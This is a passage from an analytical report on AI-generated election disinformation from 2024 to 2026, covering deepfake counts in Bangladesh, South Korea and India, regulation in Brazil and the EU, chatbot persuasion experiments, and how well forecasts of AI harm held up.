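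South Korea's count of 388 isn't directly comparable with the 12 AI-related election items that BOOM found in India. South Korea's commission searched for every realistic AI clip, harmless or not, while BOOM's fact-checkers investigated only suspected falsehoods. The South Korean count depends heavily on how widely the commission searched, and it gives little indication of how many voters were deceived.

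On 27 February 2024 Brazil's electoral court, which can write election rules itself, banned synthetic audio or video that alters the voice or image of any person, living, dead or invented, to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person consents. Campaigns must label other uses of AI, and may not use a chatbot to simulate a conversation with a candidate. Under these rules, Imran Khan's cloned speeches, Golkar's AI video of Suharto and the calls in Indian politicians' voices would have been illegal. For the 2026 general election the court added a ban on publishing or promoting AI-altered content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. A candidate who uses deepfakes can lose the right to stand or, if elected, the seat.

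Enforcement has been weaker. Researchers who monitored the 2024 municipal campaign consistently struggled to find violations at scale, and the labelling rule depended on campaigns to declare their own AI use. International IDEA also found that AI intensified abuse of female and LGBTQIA+ candidates in that election. This was the best-documented harm, and the rules did not prevent it even though they were the strictest anywhere.

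### Bangladesh and Slovakia

Bangladesh's Election Commission was in no position to protect voters from deception in January 2024. The main opposition party boycotted the election, and people linked to the governing party were behind the largest known network of fake Pages. Asking Meta to remove misleading material about the opposition would have meant asking it to act against the government's supporters. The commission also had no rule on AI. Its code of conduct for the February 2026 election banned the misuse of AI, but unlabelled AI videos still circulated.

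In 2023, Slovakia's election silence law kept officials from naming the victim of the recording but did not stop a former member of parliament from posting it to his followers. *Beyond the deepfake hype* calls the silence period a remnant of the era of newspapers and broadcasting.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, with fines of up to six percent of worldwide turnover. In principle it already applied to Facebook when the recording spread, because its duties for the largest platforms began a month before the Slovak vote. Its main limit, according to Darapaneni and colleagues, is that it regulates how a platform handles risk and not what the platform ends up hosting. A company could study a danger carefully, deal with it badly and still comply. Since 2 August 2026, a separate EU law on AI has required people who publish deepfakes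 to disclose that the content is artificial, with some allowance for obvious art and satire.

### What labels do to recordings without them

India and the European Union have both settled on labels and markers of origin as their main tool. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple calculation of what this does to trust. It concerns a voter who meets a recording that has no marker and has passed a detector. The chance that it is genuine is

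(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a marker of origin, f is how often the detector flags a genuine recording as synthetic, and s is how often it catches a synthetic one.

If 300 of 1,000 political recordings are synthetic, and a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings, then 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass the detector. Without markers, a recording that passes is genuine 96 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the genuine recordings carry a marker, only 70 genuine recordings are unmarked. About 67 of these pass the detector, along with the same 30 fakes, so an unmarked recording that passes is genuine 69 percent of the time.

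The paper presents this as the system working, because it gives people a reason to mark what they want others to believe. The approach is less attractive in a Bangladeshi village, because marking a recording requires a recent phone and software, and WhatsApp strips such data from files by default. If a witness filmed ballot-stuffing on an old phone and sent the video to a reporter over WhatsApp, it would be the kind of recording voters had learned to doubt, and the politician in it could benefit by dismissing it as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

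None of this applied strongly in 2024. Garimella and Chauchard found that about 1 percent of viral WhatsApp messages were synthetic. If the share among political recordings is the same and nobody uses markers, a recording that a detector does not flag is genuine more than 99 percent of the time, even if the detector misses three fakes in ten. The calculation also assumes that voters adjust their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, but according to the paper, most do not.

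### Whether the defences worked

If measures against AI fakes were the main reason for the quiet year, AI fakes should have been more common before the measures began and in countries without them. There should also be signs of many blocked attempts.

The first prediction fails. The WhatsApp messages that Garimella and Chauchard counted date from at least six months before India voted, so they predate the Munich accord, the Indian advisory and Meta's labels. Only about 1 percent of the viral messages contained AI-made content, which means there was no large volume of it for the later measures to hold back.

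The comparison between countries is no kinder.

| Country | Measures against AI fakes on voting day | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | None that covered audio | One notorious recording, about 143,000 known views |
| Bangladesh | Meta's 2020 rule on video | 3 deepfakes among 157 debunked items |
| Indonesia | Meta's 2020 rule on video | Two deepfakes that about a fifth of voters recalled |
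| India | Munich accord, advisory from 6 May, a deepfake analysis unit | 12 AI cases among 307 election fact-checks |
| South Korea | Criminal ban for 90 days | 388 violations found |

If strong measures suppressed fakes, Bangladesh, where measures were weaker, should have had a larger AI share than India. Its share was smaller, 1.9 percent against 3.9, though the numbers are too low for the difference to mean much. The test is also weak because the countries differ in many other ways. The boycott made Bangladesh's election less contested, which gave forgers less reason to make fakes. Governments that expect trouble may also prepare for it, so strong measures may occur where the threat is greatest. Still, a large protective effect should have been visible in the comparison.

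The lack of AI cases in BOOM's later election fact-checks is weak evidence that India's advisory worked. All 12 of BOOM's AI-related election cases were among the 258 fact-checks that Jacob analysed, up to May, and none were among the 49 that followed. If the AI share had stayed at 4.7 percent, a run of 49 without a case would still happen about one time in ten. The vote also ended on 1 June, which removed the forgers' reason to continue, whatever the Commission had advised.

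Evidence of blocked attempts is also thin. OpenAI refused 250,000 requests, but a request for a picture of Trump, for example, may have been harmless. Nobody knows how many of the people who asked meant to deceive anyone, or how many then used another tool.

The narrower claim that deterrents and quick rebuttals may have helped is harder to dismiss. Daepp and colleagues think fear of prosecution and of a ruined reputation kept many Indian creators away from deceptive deepfakes, though those deterrents existed long before 2024. In Slovakia, Denník N exposed the fake recording within an hour of its appearance on Facebook, and Šimečka's party finished within half a point of its polling average. The party might have done worse if the newspaper had been slower, but there is no Slovak election without a quick rebuttal to compare. The rebuttal also did not depend on the Munich accord, because the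 journalist whose voice was faked could identify the fake herself.

General protections such as WhatsApp's forwarding limits may have reduced the reach of every kind of falsehood, but they cannot explain why AI made up so little of the total, because they slow cheapfakes and deepfakes equally. Measures aimed at AI most likely had little to do with the small amount of AI disinformation in 2024. That year's elections do not show how well those measures would work against forgers determined to use AI.

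### Removing fakes and policing dissent

The World Economic Forum had warned that governments might use the fight against false information to silence opponents. A government that can remove fakes quickly can also remove accurate criticism, and it is usually competing in the election itself. In Bangladesh in January 2024, the government with this power was run by a party whose associates Meta linked to 98 deceptive Pages.

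Darapaneni and colleagues explain why India's system encourages the removal of too much content. A ministry or court decides what is unlawful, and the platform carries out the order. Officials face no penalty for ordering the removal of a legitimate post, and a platform can lose its legal protection for removing too little but not for removing too much. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, adds that short deadlines leave people hardly any time to review each item, so companies will rely on software that handles parody and satire badly.

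Critics could point to Delhi in October 2026, when the IT ministry urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). The authorities also extended an order against Bitchat, a Bluetooth messaging app, ahead of demonstrations planned for 10 October. Police arrested a man over a fabricated AI video and had about 300 posts taken down, according to Waje's *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down* (12 October 2026). The total reached 500 two days later.

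The police replied that they were fighting misinformation. In Hindustan Times' *Delhi Police takes down 500 protest-related social media posts* (2026), they said a preliminary investigation had traced several of the posts to accounts outside India, including in Pakistan. Defenders of the rules can add that the ministry told platforms to stay within the law and also asked for labels and context, and that removal notices must now give reasons. The old 36-hour deadline was too slow to stop a rumour that might start a riot the same evening.

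That is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, and the fabricated video suggests that some of the worry was justified. But the explanation covers only "several" of the 500 posts, and a post from Pakistan can be true. One AI video is a small part of 500 removals, so most of them may have had nothing to do with AI. A published list of the posts, with the reason for removing each, would let outsiders judge how many were false rather than merely unwelcome.

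## The view that 2024 was too early to judge

Most rules and labels against AI fakes came too late to explain why there were so few fakes in 2024. Some analysts think 2024 was too early to judge the threat, because forgers had only just got hold of generative AI and the tools were still rough. In their view, the small number of fakes in one year is poor evidence of what will happen once the tools are better and forgers are used to them.

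IFES, a non-profit that supports election authorities, expects synthetic content to become more common soon and warns against relaxing because of the early data. Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler made a fuller case in an October 2024 analysis for the Munich Security Conference. They accepted that AI had had a negligible effect on that year's elections so far and offered four explanations. New laws and company pledges had made deception harder. Campaign professionals worried about their reputations. Most voters had firm preferences, and disinformation mainly reached people who were already partisan. AI output still had room for improvement, so forgers already skilled at misleadingly editing real videos gained little by switching to AI.

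Of these explanations, only voters' loyalties look durable. The tools keep improving, campaign professionals may stop holding back once a rival does, and the Munich accord's commitments ran only to the end of 2024. As evidence about better software, the 74 national elections that year are also closer to a single trial, because everyone who forged anything used roughly the same generation of software.

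Carr and Köhler expected trouble from three trends. First, chatbots would become more persuasive, especially "companion" bots that imitate a friend, because people believe messengers they trust. Second, AI material would become so common that campaigns would drop their restraint and voters would struggle to tell what was real. There were already signs of this in 2024. An Indian candidate dismissed a recording in which he criticised his own party as a deepfake, although fact-checkers found it authentic. After Joe Biden left the American race, people falsely claimed that his Oval Office address was a deepfake. Third, a flood of mediocre AI content might lead people to give up on political news.

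The problem with saying "not yet" is that anyone can repeat it after every quiet election. Carr and Köhler partly avoid this by giving a rough date, writing that conditions might be vastly different by the next major election cycle. Others doubt that the quality of the tools mattered much. Daepp and colleagues think fear of prosecution and of a ruined reputation held creators back more than the tools' limits did.

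Later elections can test whether AI disruption is just a matter of time, which Kapoor and Narayanan deny. A growing share of fakes made with AI would not be enough to prove them wrong, because forgers might be using AI for lies they would otherwise have told with a photo editor. Their view would be contradicted if AI increased the total number of falsehoods, reached new audiences or persuaded people better than older methods do.

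### Bangladesh's next election

Bangladesh is the best test of this view because it held its next general election only two years later, on 12 February 2026. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), which had boycotted the 2024 vote, ran against an alliance led by the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, and the Awami League did not take part. The BNP won, and its leader, Tarique Rahman, became prime minister.

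Dismislab, a Bangladeshi group that checks facts and studies online falsehoods, published Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, which pooled the work of nine fact-checking organisations. These organisations had debunked 1,185 different political falsehoods, 528 of them directly about the election. Around 12 percent of those 528 involved AI. The table compares this with the count by Rahman, Dip and colleagues for the 2024 election.

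| | 2024 election | 2026 election |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 54 days, ending on polling day | 72 days, ending 8 days after polling day |
| Fact-checking organisations | 4 | 9 |
| Election falsehoods | 157 | 528 |
| What counted as AI | Deepfake videos | Anything generated or manipulated with AI |
| AI items | 3 (1.9%) | About 63 (12%) |
| Contest | BNP boycott | BNP against a Jamaat-led alliance |

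AI's share rose about sixfold. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence interval for 2026 is about 9 to 15 percent, well above the interval for 2024.

The change of definition explains part of the rise. Nearly seven in ten of the AI items in 2026 were videos, so the figure to compare with 1.9 percent is about 8 percent. If the supposed phone calls that fact-checkers passed over in 2024 were also AI-made, the share could have risen about two and a half times instead of six.

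Having more fact-checkers and a longer period should have raised the number of AI fakes and of ordinary falsehoods alike, so the share made with AI should have stayed the same unless the additional organisations looked harder for AI fakes.

The difference between the two contests is harder to dismiss. Sumon Rahman, the Dhaka media researcher, had attributed the low investment in fakes in 2024 to the boycott, whereas in 2026 both main parties had something to gain. AI's share could therefore have grown because the tools had improved or because forgers had more reason to make an effort, and evidence from Bangladesh alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

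The 2026 count has 371 more falsehoods than the 2024 count, and only about 60 of the additional ones involved AI. Falsehoods made in other ways tripled, from 154 to about 465. The 2026 election was a real contest and more people were checking it, which seems to be why the counts of both AI and other falsehoods rose.

### Photocards, silence and withdrawals

Forged photocards were still the most common format, at 54.5 percent of cases. One card in the style of the newspaper Prothom Alo claimed that a leader of the BNP's student wing had threatened to kill Hindus in their homes if they did not vote for the party. Others showed invented exit polls with Jamaat's candidates far ahead. A forger can make such a card from a copied template and one sentence, and the newspaper's name makes it credible. Using a video generator would take longer and would not make people trust the newspaper more.

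AI was more common in video, where it saves the most work. Videos of all kinds made up 30.3 percent of the cases, or about 160. If seven in ten of the 63 AI items were videos, AI was involved in about 44 of them, more than a quarter of all the videos. The rest included old footage and clips of security drills that people passed off as attacks on polling stations.

Many forecasters had worried about the 48-hour silence period before the vote. Fact-checkers recorded 95 election falsehoods in those two days, nearly a fifth of the total. These included claims that candidates had withdrawn or been arrested, that police had seized ballot papers and that the election was off. Yet only 11 of the 150 AI cases that fact-checkers found across all political topics fell in this period. Raso suggests that short claims and procedural rumours are quicker to produce than synthetic video. That is plausible,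 but most of these claims must have spread as photocards or captioned footage, since plain-text posts made up only 2.1 percent of the whole collection.

The 11 AI cases in the last two days were also only three fewer than the roughly 14 expected at AI's usual share of political claims. Raso reports that 88 percent of the political claims checked in those two days concerned the election, which implies that about 108 political claims were checked in total. AI therefore accounted for about 10 percent, compared with 13 percent in the rest of the period. AI fakes did become more frequent, at five or six a day compared with an average of two, but other falsehoods increased slightly more.

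Fake withdrawals like those of 2024 also appeared in Bangladesh's 2026 election. On polling day, AI-made videos showed two independent candidates, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur in Narayanganj-2 and Samiran Dewan in Khagrachhari, leaving the race and asking people to vote for a rival. A false post made without AI claimed the same about a BNP candidate in Barguna-2. Dismislab found that 22 constituencies were decided by fewer than 5,000 votes each, so a video that persuaded 2,500 people to switch could change the winner in one of them. Nobody has shown that a fake withdrawal did so in 2026, and the evidence that one could is no better than it was in 2024.

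### Invented voters

A count of debunked falsehoods misses most of the AI material in the Bangladeshi campaign. For *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, also written for Dismislab, Abrar and Islam picked 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI video. They collected everything these accounts posted from 1 to 15 January 2026, along with videos from linked accounts on other platforms. They found 807 AI videos, with 576 on Facebook, 181 on YouTube and 50 on TikTok. Some appeared on several platforms, so the number of distinct videos may be closer to 600.

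The researchers chose these pages because they posted AI videos, so the total does not measure what share of campaign material was AI-made. It does show how much a few people could produce, since each page posted an average of nearly two AI videos a day. One administrator ran three of the pages, wanted an Islamic party in power and said the pages also earned some income.

Many of the videos showed ordinary people who do not exist. An old man in a market said he would vote for the BNP because its welfare cards would let him stop working as a day labourer. A police officer praised Jamaat, and a Hindu woman promised that her community would vote for it. In one fake street survey, five of seven people favoured Jamaat. These characters have no reputations to damage, and a fact-checker can hardly rate their opinions as false, but each video misleads people about what their neighbours think.

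Labels did not help most viewers. They were missing from 60 percent of the videos on Facebook, more than 94 percent on YouTube and all 50 on TikTok. Facebook showed its labels only in its main app, not on computers or in Facebook Lite, a lighter version of the app.

The Bangladeshi videos were realistic and mostly unlabelled, unlike the cartoonish images that cautious Indian creators made in 2024. The page administrators had little to lose because few viewers could name them, so the difference fits the view that fear had restrained the Indian creators. Better tools probably helped too. The first two videos that Abrar and Islam describe cut to a new scene every eight seconds, presumably because the software made clips of that length.

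The researchers think the videos influenced voters, but their evidence is a set of comments. Under the old man's video, one user wrote "Thank you uncle". Comments like this suggest that some viewers thought he was real. They do not show that anyone changed sides, and supporters are the people most likely to watch and praise a partisan page's videos.

### South Korea and other repeat counts

South Korea avoids one of the problems with Bangladesh, because its 2024 and 2025 elections were both genuine contests and the same ban on realistic AI campaign material applied to both. Ahn (2026) gives the interior ministry's figures in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*. The authorities detected 388 illegal items around the parliamentary election of April 2024 and 10,510 around the presidential election of June 2025, 27 times as many.

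The growth then slowed. Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reports 10,319 deletion requests by 27 May 2026, a week before local elections, up from 8,832 a week earlier. At that pace, the total would have reached nearly 12,000 by polling day. But local elections usually stir less passion than presidential ones, so this is weak evidence that AI campaigning has peaked.

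The Korean figures still include harmless material. Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* reports that during the 2025 campaign, the election commission told internet companies that a deepfake was illegal if there was even a slight possibility of misunderstanding. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) quotes an official who said people often complain about interference with posts "simply made out of fan support".

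Very few cases were serious enough for more than deletion. Up to 20 May 2026, the commission had issued two criminal complaints, one request for an investigation and 32 warnings, equal to 0.4 percent of its deletion requests. One complaint concerned Park Seong-jin, a candidate for mayor of a district in Ulsan who later withdrew. He had posted a fake news report that TIME magazine had picked him to lead the district. The totals also depend on how many people are searching, and since December 2025 the commission has had a special team of 440. The extra staff are unlikely to explain all of the 27-fold rise, but because of them it is unclear how much of the rise was real.

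At the Indian fact-checker BOOM, the share of fact-checks that involved AI rose from about 8 percent in 2024 to 20.5 percent in 2025. These figures include scams, so they are better evidence about AI tools than about elections.

In Germany's 2025 election, the far-right party AfD used AI more than any other party. Democracy Reporting International found AI-generated content in about 7 percent of posts by AfD accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The party used AI openly, and one election cannot show a trend.

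Lists of reported incidents will be less useful for such comparisons than they were in 2024. According to CIVICUS, there are no comprehensive data on election deepfakes in 2025 because news coverage has fallen notably. A shorter list for 2025 might therefore reflect less interest from editors rather than fewer deepfakes.

Each of these comparisons is flawed in its own way. Bangladesh had a different kind of contest, South Korea may have searched harder, and BOOM's total includes scams. But they all point the same way, so Carr and Köhler were very probably right that AI content would become much more common.

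### Chatbots that argue

The forecast that AI would become more persuasive rests on different evidence. In December 2025 two groups of researchers, one writing in *Nature* and the other in *Science*, published large experiments in which people talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds.

In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two, and rated their preference again. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual and to adapt its case to the person's stated views (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

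After about six minutes, the model arguing for Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about ten points. Simon and Altay's case for small effects relies mostly on American evidence, and the larger shifts elsewhere suggest that American partisans may be unusually hard to move.

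The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion on policies. It recruited 76,977 British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average effect, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, was 9.4 points. The study estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who began by disagreeing by 26.5. These effects are larger than the American ones, perhaps because people usually hold opinions on housing or transport policy less firmly than a preference for a president.

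Carr and Köhler thought that chatbots in 2024 could not personalise an argument and lacked their audience's trust. Personalisation turned out to matter little, since giving the models information about the person they were talking to raised the effect by less than half a point. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did worse.

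In an average conversation, the models made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, they made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 percent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. One model that was told to make things up made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Such errors are misinformation more than disinformation, because whoever deploys the bot need not intend any particular falsehood.

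Company safeguards would not stop AI persuasion either, because people can make freely available models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that anyone can download, generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn and had a second model choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to about nine, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model from 2024. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders, and the AI was more persuasive.

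### From the laboratory to a campaign

A campaign would have to find voters who want to talk to a chatbot, whereas an experiment can instruct its participants to do so. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues earned a fixed fee after two exchanges, but their conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, so people were willing to talk longer than required. However, they had signed up for a survey, and the researchers doubt that many voters would sustain a demanding political discussion with a chatbot in ordinary life.

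Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. This could have made the measured effects too small, if the warning put people on guard, or too large, if they tried to be agreeable. The experiments also had no rival campaign to answer the chatbot. The effects faded, too. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the shift that one commercial model produced in Britain remained.

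The British experiments also give a rough idea of how much persuasive effects can shrink between a laboratory and a campaign. Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation, and it moved them by about seven points. In the field experiments that Simon and Altay rely on, campaign messages to real American voters had an average effect of about zero on candidate choice. The British experiments measured policy opinions rather than votes, but nearly all of a seven-point effect can evidently disappear outside a survey. A conversation moved people 41 to 52 percent more than the written message, so if a message moved voters by a tenth of a point in a real campaign, a conversation might move them by 0.15.

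Suppose that a shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale meant that 3.9 percent of listeners changed their vote, which is a generous estimate of the chatbot's effect. To produce Robert Fico's lead over Michal Šimečka in the Slovak election, the chatbot would have had to persuade 73,941 voters to switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's. That would have taken 1.9 million conversations with Šimečka's supporters, more than three times as many as the party had. Even if ten percent of listeners had switched, the party would not have had enough supporters. But changing the 7,296 votes that could have cost Fico his majority would have taken about 187,000 conversations, which is a lot for a campaign but conceivable for software.

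The Indian phone agents that answered voters in a politician's cloned voice were an early attempt to reach people through private conversations. If one succeeded, the methods researchers used in 2024 would hardly detect it, because a private conversation doesn't go viral, produces no clip for fact-checkers to debunk and is different for every voter. Of all the developments Carr and Köhler warned about, the 2024 elections are least reassuring about this one.

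### More fakes and their effect

The later counts are good evidence that the small shares of AI content in 2024 were not permanent. People in Bangladesh and South Korea adopted generative AI quickly, and it has taken over part of the work that forgers once did by hand. Simon and Altay did not claim that the shares would stay small, but argued that voters would be hard to persuade however much AI content there was.

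The counts include much less information about reach. A controversial AI image in South Korea in May 2026 seemed to show the politician Cho Kuk from behind, carrying shopping through a market. It had thousands of views when his campaign denied making it, far fewer than the Slovak recording. One clip shared by a former member of parliament may reach more people than ten thousand such images combined.

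The effect of AI fakes depends on what they replace. If a forger uses an AI video instead of a photocard to falsely announce that a candidate has withdrawn, AI's share of disinformation rises but voters see the same lie. In Bangladesh, there is no sign yet that AI fakes have replaced photocards or added much to the total number of falsehoods.

As AI fakes become more common, politicians gain more from the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician who calls a genuine recording fake has a more believable excuse when one debunked election story in eight involves AI than when the figure was one in fifty. Researchers would need surveys to find out whether voters accept the excuse more often, and the best design to copy is Indonesia's two-round survey from the 2024 campaign. If they repeated it before the 2029 election, they could see whether loyalty still decides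 what people believe when the fakes are better and more common.

South Korea's local elections of June 2026 show the risk of judging harm by the number of deepfakes. The authorities had asked for the removal of more than ten thousand deepfake posts, but the damage to public trust that made headlines the morning after the vote had another cause. Park (2026) reports in *Ballot shortages damage public trust in June 3 local elections* that polling stations in southern Seoul ran short of ballot papers. Hundreds of people protested, claims of fraud spread, and the election commission rejected calls for a new vote. Years of doubtful videos may have made some protesters quicker to suspect fraud, but nobody has measured that effect, and the shortage alone was reason enough for anger.

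## What the record says about forecasting harm from AI

In 2023 and early 2024, politicians, journalists and researchers predicted how AI would affect the coming elections. Most of the famous predictions can't be judged right or wrong, because the people who made them never said what would have to happen, or by when.

### The famous warnings

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, collect some of the most quoted warnings. In September 2023 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In April 2024 Aspen Digital, part of an American think tank, published a remark that anyone who wasn't worried was "not paying attention". Calvet-Bademunt adds a Washington Post headline from the same month and the European commissioner Věra Jourová's comparison of political deepfakes to "an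 atomic bomb". Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023) includes a prediction about how history would remember 2024 by Nancy Gibbs, who directed a Harvard centre on media and politics.

| Date | Forecaster | Short wording | Could anyone check it? | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Kapoor and Narayanan | A leaked language model will not set off a wave of lies | Yes, by looking for reports of misuse after a few months | Right, as far as anyone has reported |
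| September 2023 | Maria Ressa | "Tech-enabled Armageddon" | No | No verdict possible |
| October 2023 | Nancy Gibbs | "The first AI election" | No | Arguably true whatever AI did |
| October 2023 | Simon, Altay and Mercier | Fears about AI misinformation are overblown | Its direction, but it gave no number | Right, on the 2024 counts |
| January 2024 | Casey Newton, technology journalist | Slovakia's case "will likely soon occur in many more countries" | Only after someone defines the case | Depends on the definition |
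| April 2024 | Washington Post headline | Deepfakes "threaten to upend global elections" | No | No deepfake is known to have upended one, but the headline said only "threaten" |

None of the warnings includes a measure, a deadline or a threshold, and some were almost certain to come true. In August 2024, for example, the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) that AI misinformation "will definitely impact" the American vote but that nobody knew by how much, so a single changed vote would make the prediction true.

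Hetzner (2024), reporting on two political consultants who feared that AI could sway close elections, came closer to setting a threshold. About 44,000 votes in three states decided the 2020 American election, so about 22,000 people switching sides in the right places would have produced a tie. But the consultants did not estimate how many votes a deepfake could move, so there was nothing to compare with the 22,000.

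The sceptics fared better, though their wording was not much more precise. Simon, Altay and Mercier could still have used the word "overblown" if AI had made 15 percent of the falsehoods that fact-checkers caught in 2024, instead of 8 percent at most. But they gave a reason that others could test, which was that most people get their news from mainstream outlets and would hardly notice better fakes elsewhere. *Beyond the deepfake hype* doubts that this holds where people trust the news as little as Slovaks do, and nobody has measured whether it does.

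Mayank Vatsa's forecast for his Indian laboratory was at least fifty times too high, making it one of the worst of the year. It was also one of the most useful, because anyone can see how far off it was.

### Questions with a deadline

Volunteers on forecasting platforms did better than this. They put probabilities on questions that have a deadline and rules for settling them, and the site combines their answers into a crowd forecast. A good example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate*, on whether Meta would report that an influence operation may have used a language model. The organisers named the documents that would settle the question and ruled out malware that merely posed as a chatbot. The crowd's last forecast was 16 percent, and the event did not happen.

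It happened a few months later, when Meta reported on the Israeli firm STOIC in May 2024. The crowd's forecast for 2023 was correct, but a prediction that it would happen "soon" would also have been correct.

Metaculus, another such platform, ran five relevant questions, all of which have formal answers. One, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, was about the 2018 elections. Another, *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage*, is from 2022. The other three are from 2023: *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"*, *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* and *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country*.

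| Question | Last crowd forecast | Steady forecast with the same score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake of a 2018 US candidate gets 2 million views | 20% | 23% | No |
| A damaging deepfake makes a major front page in 2023 | 75% | 62% | Yes |
| Meta reports an AI-driven campaign of fake accounts aimed at the 2024 US presidential vote | 66% | 72% | No |
| A politician in a G20 country blames a major election loss on a deepfake before 2025 | 1% | 65% | No |
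| People widely attribute a major attack on G20 voting systems to AI before 2025 | 0.1% | 7% | No |

The crowd's last forecast can make it look more accurate than it was. By December 2024 it was clear that no G20 politician had blamed a defeat on a deepfake, so 1 percent was easy to forecast. Metaculus also publishes a score that averages over the life of the question. At each moment it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability that the crowd gave to what eventually happened. A constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0, and complete certainty in the correct outcome scores 100. The crowd scored −51.7 on the politician question, the same as if it had answered 65 percent throughout. For much of those nineteen months it must have put the chance of such a claim above 50 percent.

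On the three questions about 2024, the crowd's average score was about −15, slightly worse than the score for answering 50 percent to everything. Three questions are too few to show that crowds are bad at forecasting harm from AI, and people tend to write questions about dramatic events, most of which don't happen. Still, the results suggest a pattern, in which the crowd was right that a damaging deepfake would make the news but wrong about organised campaigns and politicians' reactions.

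Nick Clegg of Meta told reporters, according to Dawn, that "the delta between what was expected and what appeared is quite significant". This is the company's own account, and a forecast that depends on Meta's announcements can't be more reliable than they are.

Precise rules also separate the existence of a fake from its use. Manifold's *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt*, a small prediction market on the 2024 American presidential race, counted a fabricated recording only if one party or its allies used it as evidence against an opponent. The market closed with the answer "no".

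### One warning, made checkable

Newton's prediction is the most interesting to rewrite because it refers to something that had happened. Suppose he had written, "By 31 December 2024, what happened in Slovakia will have happened in at least five more countries." Whether this came true would depend on what one thinks happened in Slovakia.

| Meaning of "what happened in Slovakia" | Figures for 2024 | Answer |
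|---|---|---|
| An AI-made fake of a politician became a campaign story | GMF found a significant deepfake campaign in 39 percent of elections since autumn 2023 | Yes |
| The fake reached about 3 percent of registered voters, as the Slovak clip did if every known view was a different person | 23 percent of Indonesian voters recalled the Paloh recording; no comparable survey exists for other countries | Unknown, with one country confirmed |
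| The fake changed which party or candidate came first | No documented case, and almost certainly not in Slovakia either | No |

GMF used its own standard for "significant," and its count begins a few months before the period Newton's forecast covers. Even so, 39 percent of the year's dozens of national elections is well above five countries.

Forecasters were right that convincing fakes would become cheap to make and that people would make them in many places, but many then assumed that the fakes would reach large numbers of voters and change results. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster in 2023 gave a 95 percent chance that fakes would become cheap to make, a 30 percent chance that one would then reach a large part of an electorate, and a 5 percent chance that this would change a national result. The chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.05, or about 1.4 percent, but a person who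 worried mainly about the tools would feel about 95 percent sure that a result would change.

Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse*, published before the 2024 US election, predicted that AI would escalate existing threats without adding new kinds. That has held up fairly well, but the prediction included no figure for how much escalation to expect, so it could hardly have failed.

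### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to score than forecasts of harm because they usually come with numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and an actual score of 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The only bad miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

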